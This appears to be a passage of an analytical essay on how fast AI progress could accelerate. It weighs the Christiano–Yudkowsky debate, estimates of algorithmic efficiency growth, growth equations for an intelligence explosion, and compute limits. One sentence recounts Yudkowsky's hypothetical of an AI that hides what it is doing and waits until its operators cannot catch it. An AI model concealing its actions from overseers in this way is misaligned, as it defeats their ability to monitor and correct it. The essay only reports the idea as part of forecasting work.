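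If this happened at the same time for every task in AI research, progress would suddenly accelerate even though the assistant had improved gradually. Christiano accepts the general point, and told Yudkowsky that a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse or are unable to use AI for AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing. But research tasks differ greatly in how hard they are to check, so a simultaneous switch is unlikely. Coding tasks with automatic tests would come first, and judgments about expensive experiments would come much later.

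### Hanson and the sum of small improvements

The economist Robin Hanson defended gradual progress in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, ten years before Christiano's essay. As Astral Codex Ten recounts it, Hanson compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, in which many people invented and improved many technologies over decades rather than at a single moment. Each invention became a starting point for others, as mechanical gears did for steam engines and steam engines did for railways.

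Hanson's picture makes a jump unlikely because each improvement adds only a little. Fifty improvements of 10 percent each, compounded, make a process about 117 times as efficient, and a laboratory that misses one of them still reaches about 107. If a single discovery supplied the whole factor of 117, a laboratory without it would have none of that gain. On this picture, an AI system can cause a jump only by finding a great many improvements in a short time.

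But small improvements are harder to verify than large ones. If two runs of the same training program typically differ by 2 percent by chance, a laboratory might need about 32 runs of each version to be reasonably sure of a 1 percent gain. It would notice a tenfold gain at once. A field that advances through many small steps may therefore fail to adopt many of them, even with competent engineers and strong competition.

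Hanson also expected the first human-level AI systems to be copies of human brains running on computers, which now looks unlikely because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. Christiano disagrees with many of Hanson's detailed claims about AI and doesn't rely on them. Yudkowsky thinks events have counted against Hanson's views, and cites AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3, and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He said 2015 to 2020 had been even less like Hanson's forecasts than he himself had expected.

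### Inventions with no useful weaker version

Yudkowsky agrees that every powerful invention has some forerunner, but doubts that the forerunner has to be useful. The Wright brothers built earlier machines, but not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower. A year before Bitcoin, nobody launched a digital currency that contained 95 percent of its ideas and handled 10 percent as many transactions.

Christiano replies that the first working version of a technology usually appears somewhat before it matters much. His example was Codex, which he considered an impressive demonstration but still useless in 2021. The Wright brothers' plane is another good example. Its best flight on the first day lasted less than a minute, and the first non-stop Atlantic crossing was still sixteen years away. The first flight crossed a threshold, but planes became useful gradually. Nuclear weapons are different, because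 the first ones could already destroy cities. Christiano accepts them as the biggest exception to his rule, but says physicists had much stronger reasons to expect a jump from them than anyone has given for AI.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples is the human brain. Chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the same "brain tech" but far less than 10 percent of humanity's effect on the world. A small change in design apparently made language, mathematics and spaceships possible. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it does set one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful,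 and Christiano expects them to make a simple, valuable change as soon as they can.

This is Christiano's best argument against large neglected gains, but it covers only what companies pursue. Yudkowsky adds that, regardless of what evolution selected for, the example shows that a far more general mind was possible close to a limited one. AI researchers might reach something similar late and suddenly.

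Yudkowsky also argues that a process can have abrupt results even if every part of it is continuous. If each neutron in a nuclear reactor produces an average of 0.999 new ones, a population of one million shrinks to about 45 after 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, the population grows to about 22 billion. He thinks AI that improves itself may cross a similar threshold, so he isn't reassured that mediocre self-improvement will come before great self-improvement, since it might come only a month or an hour before.

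The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to. Just above the critical threshold, each generation of neutrons is only slightly larger than the last. If it is 1.001 times as large, the population takes almost 700 generations to double. A reactor or bomb can still change quickly because a generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second, but a generation of AI systems currently takes months of research and training. For a sudden takeoff from this threshold, those generations would have to become very short, or each system would have to be far better than the one before.

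Gradual progress can surprise people in another way. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI system whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in an obscure journal, but its rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. In Yudkowsky's more sinister version, an AI system that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing waits, because its operators might catch it, while one that can hide everything acts. Both stories show how AI's effects on the world could be sudden without any break in the trend of algorithmic efficiency, so they don't support Wentworth's forecast that efficiency itself will leap.

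### The missing insight

The part of the debate closest to Wentworth's argument was about individual ideas. Yudkowsky suggested the example of an AI system that fails until somebody tells its designers about batch normalization, a way of rescaling the signals inside a neural network that makes deep networks much easier to train. The system then goes from failing to working, with no useful stage in between.

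Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but thought it wouldn't happen to the leading ones, because they "have picked the low hanging fruit". Wentworth disputes that they have. Christiano's answer is convincing for ideas already in circulation, since a leading laboratory employs people who know them, but not for ideas nobody has had yet, which every laboratory lacks. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, expects an undiscovered algorithm of this kind to be decisive.

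Christiano's other answer is that new approaches usually start worse than the established ones and then improve faster. He bets that somebody will adopt a new method while it is still slightly behind, though a laboratory could wait until it was far ahead and surprise everyone. If he is right, the trend bends upward around when the new method overtakes the old one, without a jump when the idea first appears.

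Yudkowsky thinks this assumes too much about where people look. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea of "secrets", facts that people could discover but hardly anyone knows. Christiano's forecast rules out somebody spending $1 billion on the research that leads to powerful AI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky considers this quite possible, even in an industry that spends trillions. Companies were already spending billions on better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team of similar size and computing power was building anything like it.

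This objection holds even if every laboratory measures its training costs perfectly and abandons any inferior method the same day, because they could all still be working on the wrong kind of system. Christiano's case is therefore strongest for improvements to methods that several laboratories already use, and weakest for large gains that lie far from current research. He conceded that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total research spending on AI went from $100 billion over the field's whole history to $1 trillion in a single year, because the new money would arrive faster than anyone could use up the easy gains.

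### What each side would count as evidence

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet because they expected much the same things for years ahead. One candidate was income from Codex. Christiano predicted that it would quickly reach some starting level below $10 million a year and then double annually, while Yudkowsky was willing to bet on a more jagged path. Both saw flaws in the test. Programmers might adopt even a sudden improvement slowly, which would hide a jump in ability. Competition might also keep Codex's income far below its value to users.

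Christiano also thought a year of 10 percent growth in world output very likely before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that such a year would look much more like Christiano's forecast coming true, provided that AI had clearly caused the growth and it wasn't a rebound from a recession. Yudkowsky's own forecast has no comparable early sign, because he expects growth to continue as usual until the world ends. The output-doubling test has the same defect, since it could prove him right only once everyone was dead. Christiano objected that someone who makes no predictions in advance shouldn't later claim that events have proved him right.

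Christiano said he would be surprised by research that produces something worth vastly more than it cost. Even a tenfold return wouldn't surprise him if somebody had picked the case because it went well. When Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer had caused a visible jump, Christiano said it had helped significantly, but not hugely compared with making models larger. He admitted he had only one good graph in mind.

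In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed a possible counterexample, a new program called EfficientZero that reportedly learned to play Atari video games with far less practice than earlier programs. Yudkowsky said that this result, if true, flatly contradicted Christiano's view, because DeepMind had already put substantial effort into the same problem. That effort makes EfficientZero a fairer test than Go, which Christiano could say had been neglected for years. Two weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had conceded that another result was "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's view.

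In 2018, a reader of *Takeoff Speeds* suggested that AI researchers might be solving some problems with algorithms whose running time grows much faster with the size of the problem than it needs to. Replacing such an algorithm could make typical problems 100 times as fast to solve in one step. Someone, apparently Christiano, replied that he knew of no such case with a significant economic effect. He said that a single one would make him somewhat more sympathetic to a fast takeoff, and that he would probably change his view a lot if they were common. The reader had seen one case, in unpublished research of little commercial value, and thought that such leaps happen at most once or twice in the history of a heavily studied problem but are not so rare among the many problems that few people care about.

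## How a stock of easy gains would change the speed of progress

Wentworth expects algorithmic efficiency to rise by several orders of magnitude soon after AI overtakes human programmers. But AI training has been getting more efficient so quickly that developers might gain a factor of 1,000 within a few years anyway. How abrupt the takeoff would be depends on this ordinary pace of progress, on how long AI systems take to make the easy gains, and on whether those gains speed up the search for more.

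### How fast efficiency already rises

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 article by Anson Ho, collects the main estimates for language models. Each gives the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls in a year. Most of them cover pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers then teach it to follow instructions and work through problems. Two of the estimates come from teams that included Ho (2024 and 2025), one from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) and one from Scher (2025). Ho adds a guess of his own.

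| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3x | 1.5x to 64x | Pre-training only |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3x | 2x to 40x | Mostly pre-training |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6x | 2x to 50x | Mostly pre-training, across several families of models |
| Scher (2025) | 16x | 2x to 200x | How cheaply later models match an earlier level |
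| Ho's guess (2026) | 10x | 2x to 50x | All training, including post-training |

Scher's range is for his overall guess of 20x, which is slightly higher than his median result. He chose capability levels that some model had already reached, then looked for later models that reached them with less compute. This method measures catch-up progress, and a few unusual pairs of models can badly distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, it would compound to a 244-million-fold gain over a year.

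Catching up is also easier than leading because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities for about 3 percent of its training compute, but somebody had to train the original first. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities but doesn't give the leading laboratory new ones. Wentworth's forecast is about the leaders, so the catch-up figures probably make the gain he predicts look more ordinary than it would be.

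The slower estimates have problems too. Ho's models assume that every laboratory has equally good software on a given date, which is clearly false. Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be up to nine times slower than one of Ho's papers found. Ho also suspects that much of the measured progress comes from better training data. If so, numerical algorithms alone, which are the subject of Wentworth's forecast, have improved more slowly than any figure in the table suggests.

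### What a thousandfold gain is worth in years

A gain equals log(gain) ÷ log(yearly factor) years of ordinary progress. At 3x a year, a 1,000-fold gain equals 3 ÷ 0.477, or 6.3 years. AI Impacts measures a jump by subtracting the time the gain took to arrive from this number. The table shows the results for four yearly rates, the last of which is the top of Ho's range. The results assume that the factor of 1,000 includes all the progress made in the period.

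| 1,000-fold gain | At 3x a year | At 6x | At 10x | At 50x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of ordinary progress | 6.3 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Jump if collected in one month | 6.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Jump if collected in one year | 5.3 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Jump if collected in three years | 3.3 | 0.9 | None | None |

At 10x a year, efficiency improves by a factor of 1,000 in three years. If Ho's guess is right and AI systems need three years to collect the neglected gains, the efficiency trend would look normal. If they need a month, the field would end up almost three years ahead of schedule. Ordinary progress might also continue while AI systems collect these gains. The field would then end up the full 6.3, 3.9 or 3.0 years ahead however long that took, though slower collection would look more like a steeper trend than a jump.

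None of these jumps reaches ten years of progress, the minimum AI Impacts required for its list. At 3x a year, ten years of progress is a factor of about 59,000, and at 10x a year it is a factor of ten billion. So the faster efficiency already rises, the larger the stock of neglected improvements Wentworth needs for a jump worth a given number of years.

A few years of AI progress can still make a great difference. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) estimates that effective compute grew 100,000-fold to a million-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which were released about four years apart, or closer to ten million-fold with post-training. GPT-2 was barely coherent, while GPT-4 could answer questions fluently on almost any subject. A 1,000-fold gain covers roughly half of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude, if the laboratory uses it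 to train a more capable model instead of a cheaper one.

### Whether the gain speeds up later research

Once AI systems do all the research, a laboratory that makes them 1,000 times as efficient can run 1,000 times as many on the same chips. These extra researchers may find further improvements, which allow still more researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use "intelligence explosion" for the case in which this loop compresses years of progress into months or less. They describe the loop with an equation that economists use for innovation:

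dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

*A* is the quality of the software, which here can stand for algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. *E* is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to labour. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises the speed by only 41 percent, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of *A* halves its percentage growth rate.

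Under full automation, *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Doubling the software's quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. Forecasters usually express this as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

r = λ ÷ β

Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before if the value is above 1, more time if it is below 1, and the same time if it is exactly 1.

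In 2025, Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of three fields. Chan and colleagues report central values between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90 percent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Two of the three intervals are consistent with either an explosion or a loop that fades. The average central values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39.

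Chan and colleagues use this difference to estimate how soon progress would become ten times as fast. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. The growth rate rises tenfold after 8.5 doublings. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is about the present pace and corresponds to the 6x estimate above. The second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and so on. Nine doublings take about 17 months in all, after which AI advances as much in five weeks as it now does in a year.

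Under the same equation, a sudden 1,000-fold gain would multiply the growth rate by 1,000^(λ−β), so growth would speed up if λ is greater than β and slow down if it is less.

| λ − β | First 1,000-fold gain from research alone | Growth rate after a 1,000-fold gain | Next doubling then takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 18 months | 15 times as high | 9 days |
| 0 | 3.7 years | Unchanged | 4.5 months |
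| −0.2 | 7.5 years | A quarter as high | 18 months |

The first row fits neither side's argument well. With Ho and Whitfill's central values, fully automated research achieves Wentworth's several orders of magnitude in a year and a half, even if researchers have neglected no easy gains. A stock of easy gains would only make the acceleration happen sooner. In the last row, AI could make a thousandfold gain in a month and then improve more slowly than human researchers do now. This would look like a single step on a graph, and much of the later growth would have to come from chips.

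All these figures rest on the assumptions that AI does all the research, compute stays fixed, nothing else holds researchers back and a more efficient AI supplies proportionally more labour. A further assumption is that the easy gains make every remaining idea harder to find, as ordinary progress does. Truly easy gains might instead leave the rest of the work about as hard as before, and the extra labour would then raise the growth rate by far more than 15 times. Past data can't settle this, because human researchers would not have reached the easy gains yet.

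The λ value of 1.40 is also strange. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, since a second team at best doubles the output and may repeat some of the first team's work. With λ at 1.40, twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. If λ is reduced to 1 and r stays the same, the difference between λ and β falls to 0.28, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

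Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the people who published papers in each field, which leaves out people who contributed ideas from neighbouring fields. Chan and colleagues add that the estimates use training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on how efficiently a finished model runs. Compute also grew quickly throughout the period, and some methods work much better with more of it. If the growth in compute accounts for part of the measured progress, r would be lower in a loop driven by software alone.

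The estimates of r may instead be too low because of a common assumption. Forethought's earlier *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also found that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. According to Ho, the estimates behind such findings assume that software improves only 3x a year, and his guess of 10x would raise r several-fold. By his article's definition of r, the increase would be about twofold, which is still enough to bring a value of 0.6 above the threshold.

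### Whether researchers can do without more chips

Chan and colleagues leave compute out of their equation for simplicity. But an AI researcher with a promising idea usually has to test it, which takes chips, and the supply of chips doesn't grow a thousandfold when the number of researchers does. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Clever researchers can make up for some of the shortage of chips by running better-designed or smaller experiments. If this stops working beyond a certain point, extra researchers will have to wait for chips.

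In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily AI laboratories can substitute between compute and researchers, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, and the laboratories' response should reveal how replaceable the two inputs are. The measure is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in compute per employee when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

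The first version treats all research compute as equivalent and gives an elasticity of 2.58. If this is right, compute is not a major obstacle, and an explosion depends only on whether r is above 1. The second version assumes that experiments must grow in size along with the best models, because a method that helps a small model may fail in a large one. It counts how many nearly full-size experiments a laboratory can run, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. Economic theory rules out a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments produces no extra progress.

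Better algorithms don't remove this second obstacle. If a laboratory makes training ten times as efficient, its experiments can do ten times as much, but so can the full-scale training runs they have to imitate. In that case an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

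Neither version deserves much confidence. The dataset has 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training in every year, the ratio a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant in the second version. They acknowledge that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong.

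In an intermediate case, the elasticity is exactly 1 and more labour always helps a little. λ is then multiplied by labour's share of the research effort. If that share is a third, the effective λ falls from 1.40 to 0.47, well below the β of 1.01, and the loop fades. So the central estimates of r imply an explosion only if researchers can replace experiments quite easily.

But a loop could still collect a large stock of gains before it fades or compute limits it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which the inputs are mild complements, with an elasticity of about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30 times. At 30 times today's pace, the 6.3 years of progress in the first table's slowest estimate would take two and a half months. A compute bottleneck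 this mild could stop an endless explosion without preventing Wentworth's jump. Epoch AI, quoted on the same page, knows of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other in AI research.

A shortage of chips would mainly delay the gains that a laboratory can test only at full scale, and the most promising way around the shortage is better judgement about experiments. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) calls this skill research taste, and it drives the model's fastest takeoffs. AI systems with better taste learn more from each experiment, and progress accelerates if their taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The simulations range from a takeoff of a few months to one that stalls until more compute arrives. One author gives a 30 percent chance that superintelligence follows within a year of the full automation of coding, and a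 60 percent chance within three years. He raised both figures above the model's output, partly on intuition.

### Waiting and working in parallel

In the growth equation, each improvement helps with the next one immediately. In practice, AI improves in rounds. A laboratory designs a model, trains it, puts it to work on research and uses the results in the next model. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of one round the generation time and argues that forecasters have neglected it.

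In the equation, with λ − β at 0.39, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 19 months. Nobody expects infinite efficiency, but many economic models predict this vertical rise whenever growth is faster than exponential. Ord proves that it requires the generation time itself to shrink towards zero, and quickly. If each round takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, and efficiency stays finite however much each one adds. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β. It passes 1 under the same conditions as λ ÷ β.)

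A three-month round shows how much difference this makes. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can already take that long or longer. If AI researchers keep the ability they had at the start of each round, the equation gives these results:

| Months | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 27 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 18 | 109 | 383 | 1,960 |

Efficiency now passes 1,000 after 30 months instead of 18, but it rises in steps, the last of which is a fivefold improvement from one model to the next. Long rounds slow an explosion but make each new model a bigger jump from the last. Christiano expects a slightly weaker system to come first, but that is less likely when consecutive releases are separated by the equivalent of five years of ordinary hardware growth, or even one year of software growth.

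Some rounds are much shorter than three months. An AI system can rewrite the program that feeds it tasks within seconds, and a laboratory can update a finished model without retraining it from scratch. Ord doubts that these quick loops can produce much progress on their own, because each changes only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. He considers it plausible that progress will accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off. A graph of this path would curve sharply upwards without a break.

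A larger group of researchers can also run out of useful work to do in parallel. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. If an expert AI researcher's daily work takes 500,000 tokens, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million such researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas leading companies employ thousands. The 17-month calculation starts from the present pace, so it leaves out this sudden expansion. Taken literally, with λ at 1.40, the growth equation predicts that 1,000 times as many researchers would make progress about 16,000 times as fast.

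The economist Philip Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why this is implausible. No matter how many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes. They have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually several times over. AI research has similar sequences, because many computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at the same time but don't shorten any of them.

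Researchers must also combine their results and avoid duplicating work. AI systems have an advantage here, since new copies can start with everything the others know. But identical copies have the same blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Trammell calls the tools that let more researchers work usefully at once "parallelization technology". If it improves at least as quickly as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual equation holds. If it improves more slowly but still faster than the software, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it only keeps pace with ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep accelerating. Nobody knows which case applies to AI. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined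 problem, such as training a small language model faster, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time.

If the neglected gains Wentworth describes consisted of waste in thousands of unrelated programs, thousands of AI systems could each fix one program at the same time. Within a single training program, a change that helps on its own may not help once other changes have been made, so the AI systems would need to test combinations in successive rounds.

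### How much room is left

Wentworth's jump also requires that several orders of magnitude of improvement are physically possible. The growth equation can't be used to check this, because it assumes that ideas become harder to find but never run out, which leaves improvement with no upper limit. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

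Ord lists several reasons progress might stop. The best possible neural network may be far less efficient than some other kind of AI. Training data may lack information that no algorithm can reconstruct. The first self-improving systems might also get stuck early because of their own weaknesses. If the ceiling were 10,000 times today's efficiency, a 1,000-fold gain would leave room for just over three more doublings, whatever r had been.

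Forecasters mostly approach the question through past trends. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson and Houlden's Forethought paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* relies mainly on how much the compute needed to match earlier AI performance has fallen. Past gains are weak evidence of how much room for improvement is left.

Even the size of past gains is disputed. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out almost six years after GPT-2. Ho notes that at 10x a year, software would have become about a million times as efficient in that time, which he finds hard to believe because the two models have such similar designs. At 3x a year, the gain would be about 730-fold. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 1,000, as much as the whole jump that Wentworth might be predicting.

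Greater efficiency may not improve every ability. Ord doubts that today's methods would succeed, even with unlimited compute, on tasks where no program can rate the quality of an answer. Recent training has relied heavily on tasks that can be checked automatically, so an AI might become extremely cheap to run and excellent at mathematics while its judgement in other areas hardly improved.

Ho expects automation to speed up AI progress, but he thinks compute bottlenecks will probably prevent a runaway acceleration. He still puts about a 15 percent chance on five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

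## Ordinary software: how much speed was left unused

Wentworth's argument depends partly on whether users notice bad software libraries. Speed is a good test case because anyone can time a program. Programmers have published careful timings of ordinary programs before and after tuning, and some of the differences are very large.

### From six hours to half a second

The best-known example comes from *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020), an article about how computers could keep getting faster once chip makers can no longer shrink transistors. Leiserson and colleagues took a short Python program that multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers), each with 4,096 rows and columns, and rewrote it in stages. Translating the program into C made it 47 times as fast, and the fully tuned version was 62,806 times as fast as the original (Mytton, *Paper notes*).

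*Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023), by a co-author, gives timings for a slightly longer series of versions, which MIT uses in a course. The figures below are its timings for a server with 18 processor cores.

| Version | Seconds | Gain over previous version | Gain over Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | 1x |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8x | 9x |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1x | 18x |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5x | 118x |
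| Compiler's optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 3.3x | 385x |
| Work spread over all cores | 3.04 | 18x | 6,921x |
| Matrices split into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3x | 16,197x |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9x | 30,272x |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8x | 53,292x |

*Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (Chen, 2025) explains the early steps. Python interprets each statement every time that statement runs, and this program's innermost statement runs 69 billion times. A C compiler translates the whole program into machine instructions before it runs. Java interprets the program at first, then translates the parts that run most often.

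The order of the loops matters because a processor fetches neighbouring numbers from memory together, and keeps recently fetched numbers in a small, fast memory called a cache. The processor failed to find what it needed in the cache 7.7 percent of the time with the original order, and 1 percent of the time with the better one. The program's six possible loop orders take between 178 and 3,057 seconds to do the same arithmetic.

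Splitting the matrices into blocks also helps the processor reuse numbers while they are in the cache, and vector instructions process several numbers at once. All nine versions perform the same 137 billion multiplications and additions, so the whole gain comes from fitting the program to the machine, without new mathematics.

### Why programmers leave it slow

A short calculation is enough to detect the slowness. Chen's server can do at most 836 billion operations a second, and at that speed the program's 137 billion should take about 0.16 seconds. The program takes almost six hours, so it uses less than a thousandth of one percent of the machine's speed.

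Programmers knew how to make each of these changes and could test each one in minutes, so the cost of an engineer's time best explains why these gains were left unused. In a 2018 lecture, Leiserson told students that speed is usually not a priority when people build software, and the students suggested deadlines and cost as things that matter more. Chen lists a dozen others, including correctness, security and ease of maintenance. The later versions of the program are longer, harder to read and more closely tied to one kind of chip.

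If the server costs $2 an hour, one multiplication in Python costs about $12. A scientist who needs only one can sensibly let it run overnight, but someone who needs a thousand would pay almost $12,000 and should look for a faster program. For decades, programmers could also wait for faster computers, although a 53,292-fold gain would take about 31 years if speed doubled every two years.

Programmers who multiply many matrices don't have to repeat the tuning, because others have already done it. Intel's Math Kernel Library, a set of ready-made routines for its processors, did the same multiplication in 0.41 seconds. Most of the factor of 50,000 or 60,000 is therefore the difference between a beginner's program and one that professionals were already using. Leiserson told MIT CSAIL, his laboratory, that most applications wouldn't gain as much.

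### How close the best libraries come to the limit

Schardl later found that the comparison with Intel's library had been unfair. The course had timed only the first multiplication in each run, and the library is faster on later ones, taking about 0.30 seconds. In his tests on a newer server, the library took 0.11 seconds with one setting for dividing work among the cores and 0.06 seconds with another.

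This gives Wentworth some support. Specialists who measured a rival's program underestimated its speed, which is about the easiest property to check, and an ordinary user could lose almost half the library's speed through one setting. But these mistakes accounted for factors of 1.4 and 1.8 in speed, and Wentworth's forecast depends on factors of hundreds or thousands.

On a single newer chip, the library reached about 73 percent of the theoretical maximum, so a perfect program could be only 1.4 times as fast. The differences between skilled programmers' code were small. Schardl's own code was 17 percent faster than the library on two chips and about 11 percent slower on one.

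Larger gains remain in less popular routines. For example, *A Modified Strassen Algorithm to Accelerate Numpy Large Matrix Multiplication* describes a faster way to multiply large matrices of integers in NumPy, Python's standard numerical library. Most scientific programs and neural networks multiply numbers with fractional parts, for which NumPy relies on heavily tuned routines. Christiano would expect routines to be neglected like this when few people have a reason to look for improvements.

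A program that uses little of a machine's speed may still be well written. According to the trade magazine R&D World, most leading supercomputers reach at least 60 percent of their theoretical speed on the standard ranking test, which solves large, dense systems of equations. On the HPCG Benchmark, where processors spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, four of the leading machines reach between 0.3 and 3 percent. Engineers who see such a low figure may reasonably conclude that memory sets the limit, although a similar limit in AI turned out to be partly avoidable.

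### FlashAttention

Attention is the operation in a transformer that compares the tokens of a text with one another. A text of 1,000 tokens produces a table of up to a million scores, and a model computes many such tables for each text. Until 2022, standard programs wrote each table to the graphics chip's main memory, read it back to convert the scores into weights, wrote the weights out and read them again to calculate the result. Nvidia's A100 chip also had memory beside its processing units that was about ten times as fast as the main memory but too small to hold the whole table.

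*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a new kernel, a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip. The kernel works through the table in blocks that fit into the fast memory. This is difficult because each weight depends on the total for its whole row, which isn't known until the last block.

The solution was to keep running totals. Suppose three tokens have raw weights of 1, 3 and 4 and carry the values 10, 20 and 30. The first block contains two tokens, with a total weight of 4 and a weighted sum of 70. The second block adds 4 and 120, so the weighted average is 190 ÷ 8 = 23.75. The program can discard each block after adding it to the totals. The real kernel also rescales the totals so that no number gets too large for the chip. During training it recalculates some scores instead of storing them, which takes more arithmetic but less time. Its results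 match those of ordinary attention except for rounding.

The gain was smaller against software that was already well tuned. Dao and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 3.5 times as fast as with Hugging Face's library, but only 1.7 times as fast as with Nvidia's more carefully tuned Megatron-LM. They beat the record for training the language model BERT in a public speed contest by 15 percent. That gain was probably smaller both because BERT's texts were shorter, so attention made up less of the work, and because the contestants had good reason to remove waste.

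Researchers had been trying to make attention more efficient for years. Many looked for approximations that needed fewer arithmetic operations, but some of these saved little or no time because memory traffic was the bottleneck. Common programming tools also ran each stage as a separate kernel, so most researchers had no control over what stayed in the fast memory. Nvidia engineers had described the running totals in 2018, and two Google researchers had used a similar method in 2021, which saved memory but didn't greatly increase speed.

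FlashAttention counts against Christiano's claim that leading projects have already made the easy improvements. When it appeared, transformers had existed for five years, every large language-model developer used attention, and anyone could have verified the speedup by timing it. Some laboratory may have had a similar kernel that it never published, but the public record suggests that a valuable gain went unnoticed because people with the right combination of skills hadn't looked for it.

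FlashAttention shows that widely used software can leave speed unused, but it is much weaker evidence for a jump of several orders of magnitude. The first version used only 25 to 40 percent of the theoretical speed of Nvidia's A100 chip, and a second version in 2023 raised this to between 50 and 73 percent. On the newer H100, the second version reached only about 35 percent, and a third version reached up to 75 percent in 2024. Software has to be tuned again for new chips, so some easy gains return with each generation of hardware, which spreads them over time.

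### A ceiling on better kernels

Better kernels can save only the time that chips currently waste. If a training run uses 40 percent of the chips' theoretical speed, perfect software could make it at most

1 ÷ 0.40 = 2.5 times as fast.

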